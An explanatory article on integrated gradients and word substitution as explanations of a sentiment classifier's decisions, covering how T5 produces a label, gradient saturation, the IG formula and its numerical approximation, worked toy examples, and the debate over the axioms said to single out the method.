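# Integrated gradients and word substitution as explanations of a sentiment classifier's decision

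## The classifier, its decision and the two questions asked about it

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, often a review, as positive or negative. Modern ones are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic with millions of constants, set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. Nobody can tell from these constants why a particular review was labeled negative, so researchers have developed methods that try to recover a reason afterward. Integrated gradients (IG) is a widely used feature attribution method, which means that it assigns each part of the input a number for how much that part contributed to the output. A much simpler method, counterfactual substitution, replaces a word, runs the classifier on the new text and checks the output.

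Integrated gradients and word substitution can identify different words as important. Understanding why requires a rough idea of how a classifier gets from a sentence to a label.

### From a sentence to a label in T5

T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer) is a convenient example. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) presented T5 as one model for every language task, provided that both the input and the answer are text. A short prefix specifies the task. Given the input "translate English to German: That is good.", the model should produce "Das ist gut." Classification works the same way, except that the answer is a single word.

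The sentiment task, SST-2, uses sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of movie-review sentences with human judgements of their sentiment. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included this two-class version in a benchmark of nine language tasks. SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples and 1,800 test examples.

For T5, an SST-2 input begins with the prefix "sst2 sentence:". Raffel and colleagues print one example, a line praising the director David Fincher, with the target output "positive". *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022), which follows T5's setup, lists both permitted answers, "positive" and "negative". A contributor to a Hugging Face forum thread titled *T5* ran the Fincher sentence through a small released version of the model, with no further training, and got "positive". The model could in principle output something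 other than these two words, and Raffel and colleagues give "hamburger" as an example. They would have counted such an answer as wrong, but they report that they never saw one.

With its prefix, the short review sentence "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "sst2 sentence: a sometimes tedious film". T5's tokenizer first splits this string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare word or an unusual surname tends to be split into several. The tokenizer splits the prefix in the same way, so the prefix is part of the model's input.

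The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of real numbers, in a table with one row per token. In the Base version of T5, which has about 220 million parameters (the values set by training), each row holds 768 numbers. The token for "film" gets the same row regardless of the surrounding words. IG depends on embeddings being continuous. For example, one can feed the network the point halfway between the vectors for "tedious" and "exciting" and get an output, even if no word corresponds to that point.

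The embeddings go into the encoder, which in the Base version is a stack of twelve blocks. The main operation in each block is self-attention, which replaces every vector in the sequence with a weighted average over the sequence, using weights that depend on the vectors. After a few blocks, the vector at the position of "tedious" also carries information about "sometimes" and "film". This mixing makes it hard to say what a single word contributed. If the network only added up a fixed number for each word, those numbers would be the contributions.

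The decoder, a second stack of the same size, takes the encoder's output and produces the answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every entry in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. Suppose that the logit for "negative" is 2.0 and the logit for "positive" is 0.5. (The numbers are invented, and they treat each answer as one token.) A logit means little alone, since what counts is how it compares with the others. To turn logits into probabilities, one raises *e* to the power of each and divides by the total. Over just the two permitted answers, "negative" gets

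e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / 9.04 ≈ 0.82

and "positive" gets the remaining 0.18.

The decision threshold is the probability at which the label changes, normally 0.5 when there are two answers. Since 0.82 is above it, the sentence counts as negative. Raffel and colleagues need no explicit threshold because their model outputs the token with the highest logit, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 when there are two answers. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text*, used T5 to identify which language model had written a text. Their rule compares only the tokens that stand for labels and selects the highest-scoring one.

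Applying the threshold discards a lot of information. The label stays the same when the probability of "negative" falls from 0.82 to 0.55, but changes when it falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

The gradient of a score with respect to the input gives, for each input number, the rate at which the score changes as that number changes slightly. If the "negative" logit has a gradient of 0.3 at one coordinate of the embedding of "tedious", then raising that coordinate by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. The gradient has one value per coordinate, so a single token in T5-Base has 768 of them. The result is approximate because the gradient is measured at one point and becomes less reliable further away. Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" changes many of the 768 coordinates at once, and not necessarily by small amounts, so the gradient at the original sentence may be a poor guide to how the score will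 change.

### Two questions about one decision

Suppose the classifier labels "a sometimes tedious film" as "negative". The attribution question is how much each word contributed to the target score, which is one particular output of the classifier, such as the logit of "negative". The answer is a signed number for each word, positive if the word raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The second question is whether the label would change if a given word were different. Substituting another word shows whether it does, but only for that replacement.

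*The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (Wexler and Tenney, 2020) announced an open-source program from Google that shows both on one screen, with a sentiment classifier as a demonstration. The tool's tutorial, *Salience Maps for Text*, works through this same sentence with a small SST-2 model that is not T5. The model labels the sentence negative, and IG gives "sometimes" a strong positive score. Replacing "sometimes" with "often" leaves the label negative, while replacing "tedious" with "exciting" turns it positive with very high confidence. So a word can have a high score even though replacing it, at least with this one alternative, doesn't change the label.

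The same tutorial suggests that if a token has a positive score, removing it should lower the model's confidence in that class. This is a natural reading of the score, and probably the most common one, but it turns an answer to the attribution question into a prediction about an edited text. IG does not delete any tokens to compute its scores, so the prediction needs to be checked, though it may well be correct in a given case.

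Both questions are about one decision on one sentence, so an answer to either is called a local explanation, whereas a global explanation describes how the model works across inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) use this distinction to classify explanation methods in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, and list "which tokens are most important for the prediction" separately from what the model treats as a valid opposite example. Most research is on local explanations, which are the subject of 46 of the 50 papers in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020).

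A local explanation applies only to one model's decision on one sentence. Even if "tedious" counted heavily towards "negative" here, it may not do so in "never tedious", where the encoder mixes it with different neighbours. Nor does the explanation carry over to another copy of the model. Raffel and colleagues trained T5 in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and SST-2 accuracy ranged from 91.8 per cent for the smallest to 97.5 per cent for the largest. The model card for another copy on Hugging Face, which its maker trained further on SST-2, lists 93.2 per cent accuracy on the validation set. These networks label some sentences differently, and even where their labels match, they may compute them in different ways.

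Wrong decisions need explaining as much as right ones. Madsen and colleagues give the example of the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", which has a human label of negative. The model gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18, which is below 0.5, so its label is wrong. We can ask which words contributed to the mistake and which replacement would have corrected it. For someone trying to repair the classifier, these questions are likely more useful than the same questions about a correct decision.

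### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that two properties of explanations should be kept separate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. It can have either property without the other. For example, if an attribution method marks "tedious" as the decisive word, most people would find that convincing, but the classifier may have relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but wrong account of how the model reached it.

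Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Comparing the explanation with words highlighted by humans doesn't solve this, since humans highlight the words the model should have used. Success in practice is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because they would trust the highlights that looked more sensible, even though every highlight would be unrelated to what the model computed.

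An explanation can also look odd and still describe the classifier accurately. One of the screenshots in Wexler and Tenney shows a review that the classifier got wrong, and the word scores suggest that "laughable" raised the positive score. This is a silly way to read the review, but it may be how the classifier processed it. If so, the explanation reveals a fault that someone who discarded odd-looking explanations would miss.

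A small sentiment model is the usual teaching case because the sentences are short, there are only two possible answers, and the smaller versions of T5 take little compute to run. Anyone can also see that "tedious" is a complaint and think of a word to replace it. With a model that read medical scans, most people could not tell a sensible explanation from a strange one. The drawback is that easy reviews tempt people to judge the explanations by plausibility, meaning how well they match their own reading of the review.

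Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, open with a case of this sort. For a review like "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", one method highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", while another, based on gradients, highlights "a" and "movie". The first explanation looks more plausible, and in the few examples of this kind that they examined, their tests did go against the function words. But they found no such agreement in a larger comparison, which used three language models that judged how two sentences relate, with about 400 examples per model. The correlation between an explanation's faithfulness score and its overlap with the words human annotators had marked was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. A sample of that size could miss a weak relation, and the task was not sentiment, where people and models may more often rely on the same words. Still, the result is decent evidence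 against using human agreement as a stand-in for faithfulness.

Researchers agree less on what to use instead. A model's computation doesn't come with a description in words to compare an explanation with, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, notes that they rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that the problem remains open. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is a mistake to demand a strictly faithful explanation, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out and will therefore be wrong about some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and set of inputs. They suggest that a method might fail on question answering but be faithful enough on the sentiment of movie reviews.

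## How integrated gradients computes a score

One simple way to answer the attribution question, called gradient times input, is to take the gradient at the input and multiply each of its values by the corresponding input number. This gives exactly the right answer in a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, because the gradient for each input is its weight. But neural networks are not linear, and their gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal.

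Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the standard source for integrated gradients, illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. When x is below 1, 1 − x is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and f(x) = x. When x is above 1, ReLU outputs 0 and f(x) = 1. The function therefore rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 1 and is flat after that.

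Suppose the input is x = 2 and the baseline, the reference input that stands for the absence of information, is x = 0. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0. Potts (2022) ran this case in a notebook for a Stanford course and got 0 from gradient times input and 1 from IG.

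The gradient at x = 2 is correctly zero, because a small change to x there leaves the output unchanged. But it gives no information about how the output rose from 0 to 1.

### Saturation

A score is saturated when it no longer responds to small changes in the input, even though the input matters. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the preprint that first used the name "integrated gradients", Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) measured how common saturation is in an image-recognition network. They took thirty random photographs and gradually brightened each one from black to its normal brightness. The probability of the top label flattened out for every photograph, for most of them at about 20 per cent of normal brightness.

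Converting logits to probabilities could cause part of this, since a probability can't rise above 1. But the logits flattened too, as did the outputs of earlier layers, so explaining a logit instead of a probability may reduce saturation without removing it. The preprint's hypothesis is that gradients flatten once the network has learned a feature well and the input is far from the decision boundary. If so, the gradient is least informative about the model's most confident decisions.

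One photograph in the preprint shows a camera, which the network identified with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of those regions, the label stayed the same and the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network could identify the camera without those pixels even though their gradients were high.

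The same thing happens with text. The preprint also examined a language model that predicts the next word, scaling the embeddings of the ten preceding words from zero to full size. Across twenty passages, the predicted probability typically changed in the middle of the range and was flat near the end. In one example, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 as the next word after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, and the gradients for all four words add up to only 0.0031, which is clearly too little to account for that probability. IG gave "more" a score of 0.6609, and its four scores add up to 0.5322, close to the probability itself. It is plausible that "more" should lead to "than", but that isn't evidence that the IG score is faithful.

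### The formula

IG avoids the problem by using the gradient at every point on a straight line from the baseline to the input, and not only at the end of the line. For feature i, the score is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the target score, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) equals the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. Each feature moves by the same fraction of its own distance, so at α = 0.5 every feature is halfway between its two values.

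The term ∂F/∂x_i is the gradient for feature i at one of these intermediate points. Because α covers a range of length 1, integrating the gradients along the line gives their average. The factor x_i − x′_i is the change in the feature from its baseline value to its input value. Multiplying the average gradient by this change gives a change in F, so the score is in the same units as F. If F is a probability, a score of 0.2 means 20 percentage points. A feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input gets a score of 0.

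In the ReLU example, the intermediate point is 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full increase in the function's output.

Sundararajan and colleagues note that the formula corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974, which economists use to divide the cost of a project among participants with different demands. In a text model, the features are the coordinates of the embeddings.

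### Why the scores add up

The IG scores of all features sum to the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is completeness. The proof takes only a few lines, and Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, write it out in full. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), which is the target score at a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum over all features of the gradient for that feature times the distance it has to travel:

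g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the IG scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a function's rate of change over an interval gives its total change, so the left-hand side integrates to g(1) − g(0). Since g(1) = F(x) and g(0) = F(x′), the IG scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), which is the completeness equation.

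The proof requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. A ReLU has a kink where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, but isolated kinks don't affect the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations satisfy the condition.

Because of completeness, what the scores explain depends on the model's output for the baseline. If that output is near zero, as it usually is for any particular label when the baseline is a black image, the scores divide up the whole output for the input. A sentiment classifier with two labels may well give the baseline a probability of about 0.5. The scores then account for the move away from 0.5, so it is a mistake to read them as shares of the full probability.

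### The calculation in practice

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a network with millions of parameters, so software replaces it with an average over m points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

This is a Riemann sum, which approximates the area under a curve with m thin rectangles. Potts's slides in *Analysis methods in NLP* split the calculation into five operations. The full procedure below also includes the initial choices and a final check.

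1. Choose the target score F, for example the probability of "negative".
2. Choose a baseline x′. Run the model on the baseline and on the input, and record F(x′) and F(x).
3. Choose the number of steps m and compute the m intermediate inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1, 2, …, m.
4. Run the model on each intermediate input and compute the gradient of F with respect to every feature.
5. Average the m gradients of each feature.
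6. Multiply each average by x_i − x′_i to get the feature's score.
7. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and go back to step 3.

Training software already computes gradients for all features at once, so each intermediate input takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many features there are. The method does not require any changes to the model.

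The check in the last step also catches programming errors. For example, the short demonstration loop in Potts's notebook computes the intermediate inputs as (x′ + k/m)(x − x′). This is correct there because the baseline is zero, but with any other baseline the points would lie on the wrong line and the scores would usually fail the check.

### An invented example: "dull" and "charming"

A model with two features is small enough to do the whole calculation by hand. The following model is invented. It looks for two words in a review and computes

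probability of "negative" = sigmoid(3d − c)

where d is 1 if the review contains "dull" and 0 if not, and c is the same for "charming". The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. "Dull" pushes the model towards "negative", and "charming" pushes it towards "positive" with a third of the strength.

Suppose the review contains both words, so the input is (1, 1), and let the baseline be (0, 0). The probability of "negative" is sigmoid(0) = 0.500 at the baseline and sigmoid(2) = 0.881 at the input. The scores must therefore add up to the difference, 0.381.

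At a fraction α of the way, both features equal α and the probability is p = sigmoid(2α). The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the gradient is 3p(1 − p) for "dull" and −p(1 − p) for "charming". The average of p(1 − p) along the line is 0.1904, half of the total rise, because sigmoid's argument goes from 0 to 2. Both features moved a distance of 1, so the scores are

"dull": 3 × 0.1904 = +0.571

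"charming": −1 × 0.1904 = −0.190

They sum to 0.381, as completeness requires. "Dull" raised the probability of "negative" by about 57 percentage points and "charming" took back 19.

Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the end of the line, where p = 0.881 and p(1 − p) = 0.105. It gives +0.315 and −0.105, which sum to 0.210, 45 per cent less than the rise in p. The sum falls short because the sigmoid is flatter at 2 than earlier on the line, which is a mild case of saturation.

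The ratio between the two words' scores is still 3 to 1 because both words pass through the same sigmoid, so saturation in this model shrinks the scores without changing their order. In a deep network, different parts can flatten at different points along the line, which can also change the order. If the target score were the logit 3d − c, there would be no saturation, and both methods would give +3 and −1.

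A computer would not use the exact integral. With the Riemann sum and only four steps, the calculation looks like this:

| α | Probability of "negative" | Gradient for "dull" | Gradient for "charming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.705 | −0.235 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.590 | −0.197 |
| 0.75 | 0.818 | 0.447 | −0.149 |
| 1.00 | 0.881 | 0.315 | −0.105 |
| Average | | 0.514 | −0.171 |

The scores are now +0.514 and −0.171, which sum to 0.343, about 10 per cent short of 0.381. Someone who didn't know the exact scores could still discover the error, because computing F(x) − F(x′) takes only two runs of the model.

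The sum falls short because the gradient shrinks along the line and each rectangle's height is the gradient at the far end of its step, where it is smallest. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of a similar sum. The bound grows with the square of each step's length and with how fast the gradient changes. With equal steps, doubling their number should roughly halve the error. In this example, the gap is 4.9 per cent with eight steps, 1.9 per cent with twenty and 0.4 per cent with a hundred.

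The same calculation works on real reviews if the model's features are word counts. Potts trained a small classifier of this kind on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with three labels and an accuracy of about 60 per cent. It labelled the test sentence "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best" as positive, but the correct label is neutral. With a baseline of all zeros, IG gave "best" a score of +0.434, while every other word and punctuation mark scored between −0.05 and +0.05. The model apparently treated "best" as a sign of praise, and the other words did little to offset it.

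### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They recommend checking that the scores add up to approximately F(x) − F(x′), and adding steps if they don't. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because the network was highly nonlinear, so its gradient changed a lot along the line.

Later work on language models has tended to use step counts towards the upper end. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on four generative models. Falcon, Llama and Mistral improved little after about 500 steps, while Qwen converged more slowly, so it was run with 1,000. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), by contrast, recommends eight steps for a network that models the Earth system. The right number depends on the model, so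 it is worth running the check each time.

The position of the points matters as well as their number. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation page for Captum, a widely used software library, lists a default of 50 steps and the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces the points unevenly and weights them differently. Feng and colleagues explain that m such points integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. In the "dull" and "charming" example, two Gauss–Legendre points come within 0.1 per cent of the correct total, far closer than the four equal steps. Captum returns the completeness gap, under the name "convergence delta", only if the user requests it.

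A small gap is necessary for accurate scores but doesn't guarantee them. Feng and colleagues prove that the gap equals the integration error in the total, but errors in individual scores can cancel. For example, for the invented function F = x² − y², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the exact scores are +1 and −1. Four steps of the Riemann sum give +1.25 and −1.25. Each score is 25 per cent too large in magnitude, but the two still sum to 0, so the gap is 0.

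It therefore helps to repeat the calculation with more steps and see whether the scores change. *GNN-VIEW* does this by correlating the scores from m steps with those from 2m. Correlation is a weak test, though, because it does not detect an error that makes all scores too small by the same factor. In the "dull" and "charming" example, the four-step scores are exactly proportional to the correct ones.

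A related problem is that the ranking of tokens can settle before their scores do, so a stable ranking is not enough to justify reading the scores as amounts. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains a language-model classifier's uncertainty with Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that samples baselines and points on the line at random. With a baseline of zero embeddings, changing the number of samples left the order of the tokens almost unchanged, with a median rank correlation of 0.98. But the scores missed the total they should have summed to by a median of 0.64, on a scale where the uncertainty runs only from 0 to 1. The test used only four artificial cases, so the size of the error may not be typical.

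### The first uses on text

The 2016 language model was the first text model to which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the method. The first text application in the 2017 paper is closer to sentiment analysis because it is also a classification task. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to read a question about a table and predict the type of answer, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. Programmers had previously written rules for this by hand, such as that a question starting with "when" asks for a date. The researchers wanted to find out whether IG could extract such rules from a trained network. For the baseline, they replaced every word's embedding with a zero vector.

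Many of the high-scoring words matched rules that people already used. For example, "how many" had high scores in questions that the network classified as numeric. IG also identified a phrase, "total number", that could serve as a new rule for numeric questions.

For the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?", the network correctly predicted a yes/no answer, but IG marked "charles" as a trigger, even though a person's first name has nothing to do with the type of answer. Sundararajan and colleagues call this an undesirable correlation, presumably learned from the training questions. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed it, since the prediction was right. They did not report what the network predicted with a different name in the question, so the example shows that "charles" contributed to the score but not that the prediction depended on it.

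## What the axioms establish

IG scores add up to the change in the output, but many other ways of dividing that change among the words would too. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a reason to prefer one division, and they doubted that experiments could provide it. A common experiment is to alter the highest-scoring features and measure how far the output falls. A large fall may mean that the method found the features that matter, but it may also mean that the altered input is unlike anything in the network's training data. Every test they could think of had a similar problem, so they argued from axioms, which are properties that an attribution method should have whatever the model.

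"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) argues that only path methods satisfy four of these axioms, and that IG is the only path method that also treats interchangeable features alike. The axioms are fairly uncontroversial, but both claims are false as stated, and the versions that researchers have since proved need extra assumptions.

### The axioms

The examples below treat each word as a single feature, as in the model with "dull" and "charming".

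| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. | If adding "dull" to a blank review changes the output, "dull" can't get 0. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature on which the function doesn't depend gets 0. | If the classifier ignores commas, every comma gets 0. |
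| Implementation invariance | Two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get equal scores. | Adding a redundant layer to the classifier doesn't change the score of "dull". |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. | If "dull" gets 0.4 in one classifier and 0.2 in another, it gets 0.3 in their average. |
| Completeness | The scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. | "Dull" at +0.571 and "charming" at −0.190 account for a rise of 0.381. |
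| Symmetry preservation | Two features that are interchangeable in the function get equal scores if their values are equal in the input and equal in the baseline. | If the classifier only counts complaints, "dull" and "tedious" get equal scores in a review with one of each. |

Some of these axioms rule out rival methods. Gradient times input breaks sensitivity (a), since it gave 0 to the only feature in the ReLU example. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backward through the network one layer at a time, break implementation invariance because they replace gradients with differences between two points. The chain rule makes gradients the same however the network arranges its intermediate steps, but it doesn't generally hold for such differences.

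Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, but both of the other methods give different scores for the two at (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives +1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks.

### Path methods and the claims of 2017

A path method works like IG but may take any route γ from the baseline to the input:

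score of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂x_i × γ_i′(α) dα

Here γ_i′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes at point α on the path. On a straight line, this rate is constant and equals x_i − x′_i, which gives the IG formula.

The path affects the words' scores whenever features interact. Suppose a classifier's output for "negative" is n × g, where n is 1 if the review contains "not" and g is 1 if it contains "good". If the path adds "not" first, the output stays at 0 until "good" is added, so "good" gets a score of 1 and "not" gets 0. The opposite order reverses the scores, and the straight line gives each word 0.5. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, draw the same function as a square. With n on the horizontal axis, the score of "not" is the area under the path and the score of "good" is the area above it. The two areas always sum to 1, so all of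 these paths satisfy completeness, and it can't be used to choose between them.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing instead of giving a proof. They also claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. To prove this, they supposed that one feature gets ahead of another somewhere along the path. They then constructed a function in which the two features are interchangeable and which behaves like a product exactly where one is ahead. As in the square, a path that leaves the diagonal makes the areas unequal, so two interchangeable features get different scores.

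### Why the cost-sharing theorem does not carry over

Friedman's theorem assumes that more demand never lowers a project's cost and that no participant pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for a classifier, because a word like "charming" lowers the "negative" score and must be able to get a negative attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the claim about path methods is false without these assumptions.

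Their counterexample uses the product function again. Suppose that the review contains "not" but not "good", and that the baseline contains neither word. The output n × g is 0 for both. Now take a path with a detour:

1. Bring in "good". The output stays at 0 because "not" is absent.
2. Bring in "not". The output rises to 1, and "not" gets +1.
3. Take "good" out again. The output falls back to 0, and "good" gets −1.

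The scores sum to 0, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But it gives −1 to a word that appears in neither text, whereas IG gives 0 to both words.

Friedman's theorem covers only methods that use a monotone path, on which no feature reverses direction, or average over such paths. These methods can't give a feature a negative score when the output never falls as that feature increases, so the detour is not among them. Counting detours as path methods could save the claim, but Friedman's theorem doesn't support that wider claim. Lundstrom and colleagues left a version of it as a conjecture.

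They repaired the narrower claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative scores for any feature if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Averages of monotone path methods are the only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). The proof adds a linear function to the model, steep enough that the sum never decreases, then applies Friedman's theorem to the sum and uses linearity to subtract the added part. The result extends to networks with ReLUs, provided that the paths don't run along the kinks.

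The added axiom seems reasonable for text, because it would be odd to say that a word lowered the score of "negative" if that score never fell on the way from the baseline to the review. But the repaired theorem still allows infinitely many methods, so the case for IG depends on symmetry.

### What symmetry leaves open

Symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in that case and curved in general, which gives a method that preserves symmetry but is not integrated gradients.

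*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a simpler path of the same kind. With a baseline of zero, feature i moves along x_i × t^(x_i²) as t runs from 0 to 1. For the input (1, 1), both features equal t, so the path is a straight line. For the input (1, 0.5), the features follow t and 0.5 × t^0.25, so the smaller feature covers most of its distance early. For the product function, this path attributes 0.40 to the first feature and 0.10 to the second, while IG attributes 0.25 to each.

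The symmetry axiom is especially weak for text. Two embedding coordinates will rarely be exactly equal unless a word occurs twice, so for most sentences the axiom places almost no constraint on the path.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn first tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which also applies when the two values differ, but it still allowed other paths. They then ruled those paths out with affine scale invariance, which requires that the scores stay the same if someone changes a feature's units or zero point and adjusts the model to match, such as by converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. In a text model, for example, the scores must stay the same if someone doubles one coordinate of every embedding and halves the weights that multiply it.

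The symmetry axiom singles out the straight-line path because one can rescale the features so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Every pair of features then has equal values, so symmetry applies to every pair, and all the features must change together along the path. The path is still a straight line when the rescaling is undone. The theorem therefore holds, but only among methods that use a single monotone path.

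Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would keep the straight line unless another path is justified. Others have proposed curved paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to reduce noise in the scores, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) takes a shortest path in a curved geometry. Both papers include an argument that the method preserves symmetry, because interchangeable features stay equal along the whole path. But a method whose path depends on the model generally doesn't satisfy linearity, since the average of two models may have a different path from either of them.

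### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

The restriction to a single path excludes the best-known alternative, the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose the features are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their input values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders. Each order is a monotone path, so the Shapley value is an average of path methods. It satisfies every axiom in the table, as well as non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance.

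IG and Shapley values can still disagree. Suppose the score for "negative" is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of the strengths of two complaints, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of (0, 0). The score rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Along the straight line between them, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and IG attributes the whole rise to x₁. The Shapley calculation changes the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. Changing the first leaves the score at 0 because the other feature is still 0, and changing the second raises the score to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5.

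Both answers make sense. The weaker complaint limits the score, and slightly changing x₂ would make no difference, but without x₂ the score would be 0. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces the disagreement to two further axioms. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature never lowers its score. IG violates this. If x₁ rises from 1 to 4 in the example, x₂ becomes the smaller number and the IG score of x₁ drops from 1 to 0, although the output rises from 1 to 3. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

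Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. IG satisfies this axiom, but Shapley values do not. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), IG divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for the features of a model. It is hard to see why a reader of movie reviews should insist on either axiom.

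The minimum also shows a technical weakness of IG. At (2.99, 3) IG gives x₁ all the credit, and at (3.01, 3) it gives x₁ none. At (3, 3) the scores are undefined because the straight-line path runs along the kink, where the function has no gradient. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that IG scores can jump like this for ReLU networks but change gradually if the model's gradient does. Lerma and Lucas add that the original condition for completeness, that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, is too weak. Their corrected condition limits how steep the function can be and requires a gradient at almost every point along the path.

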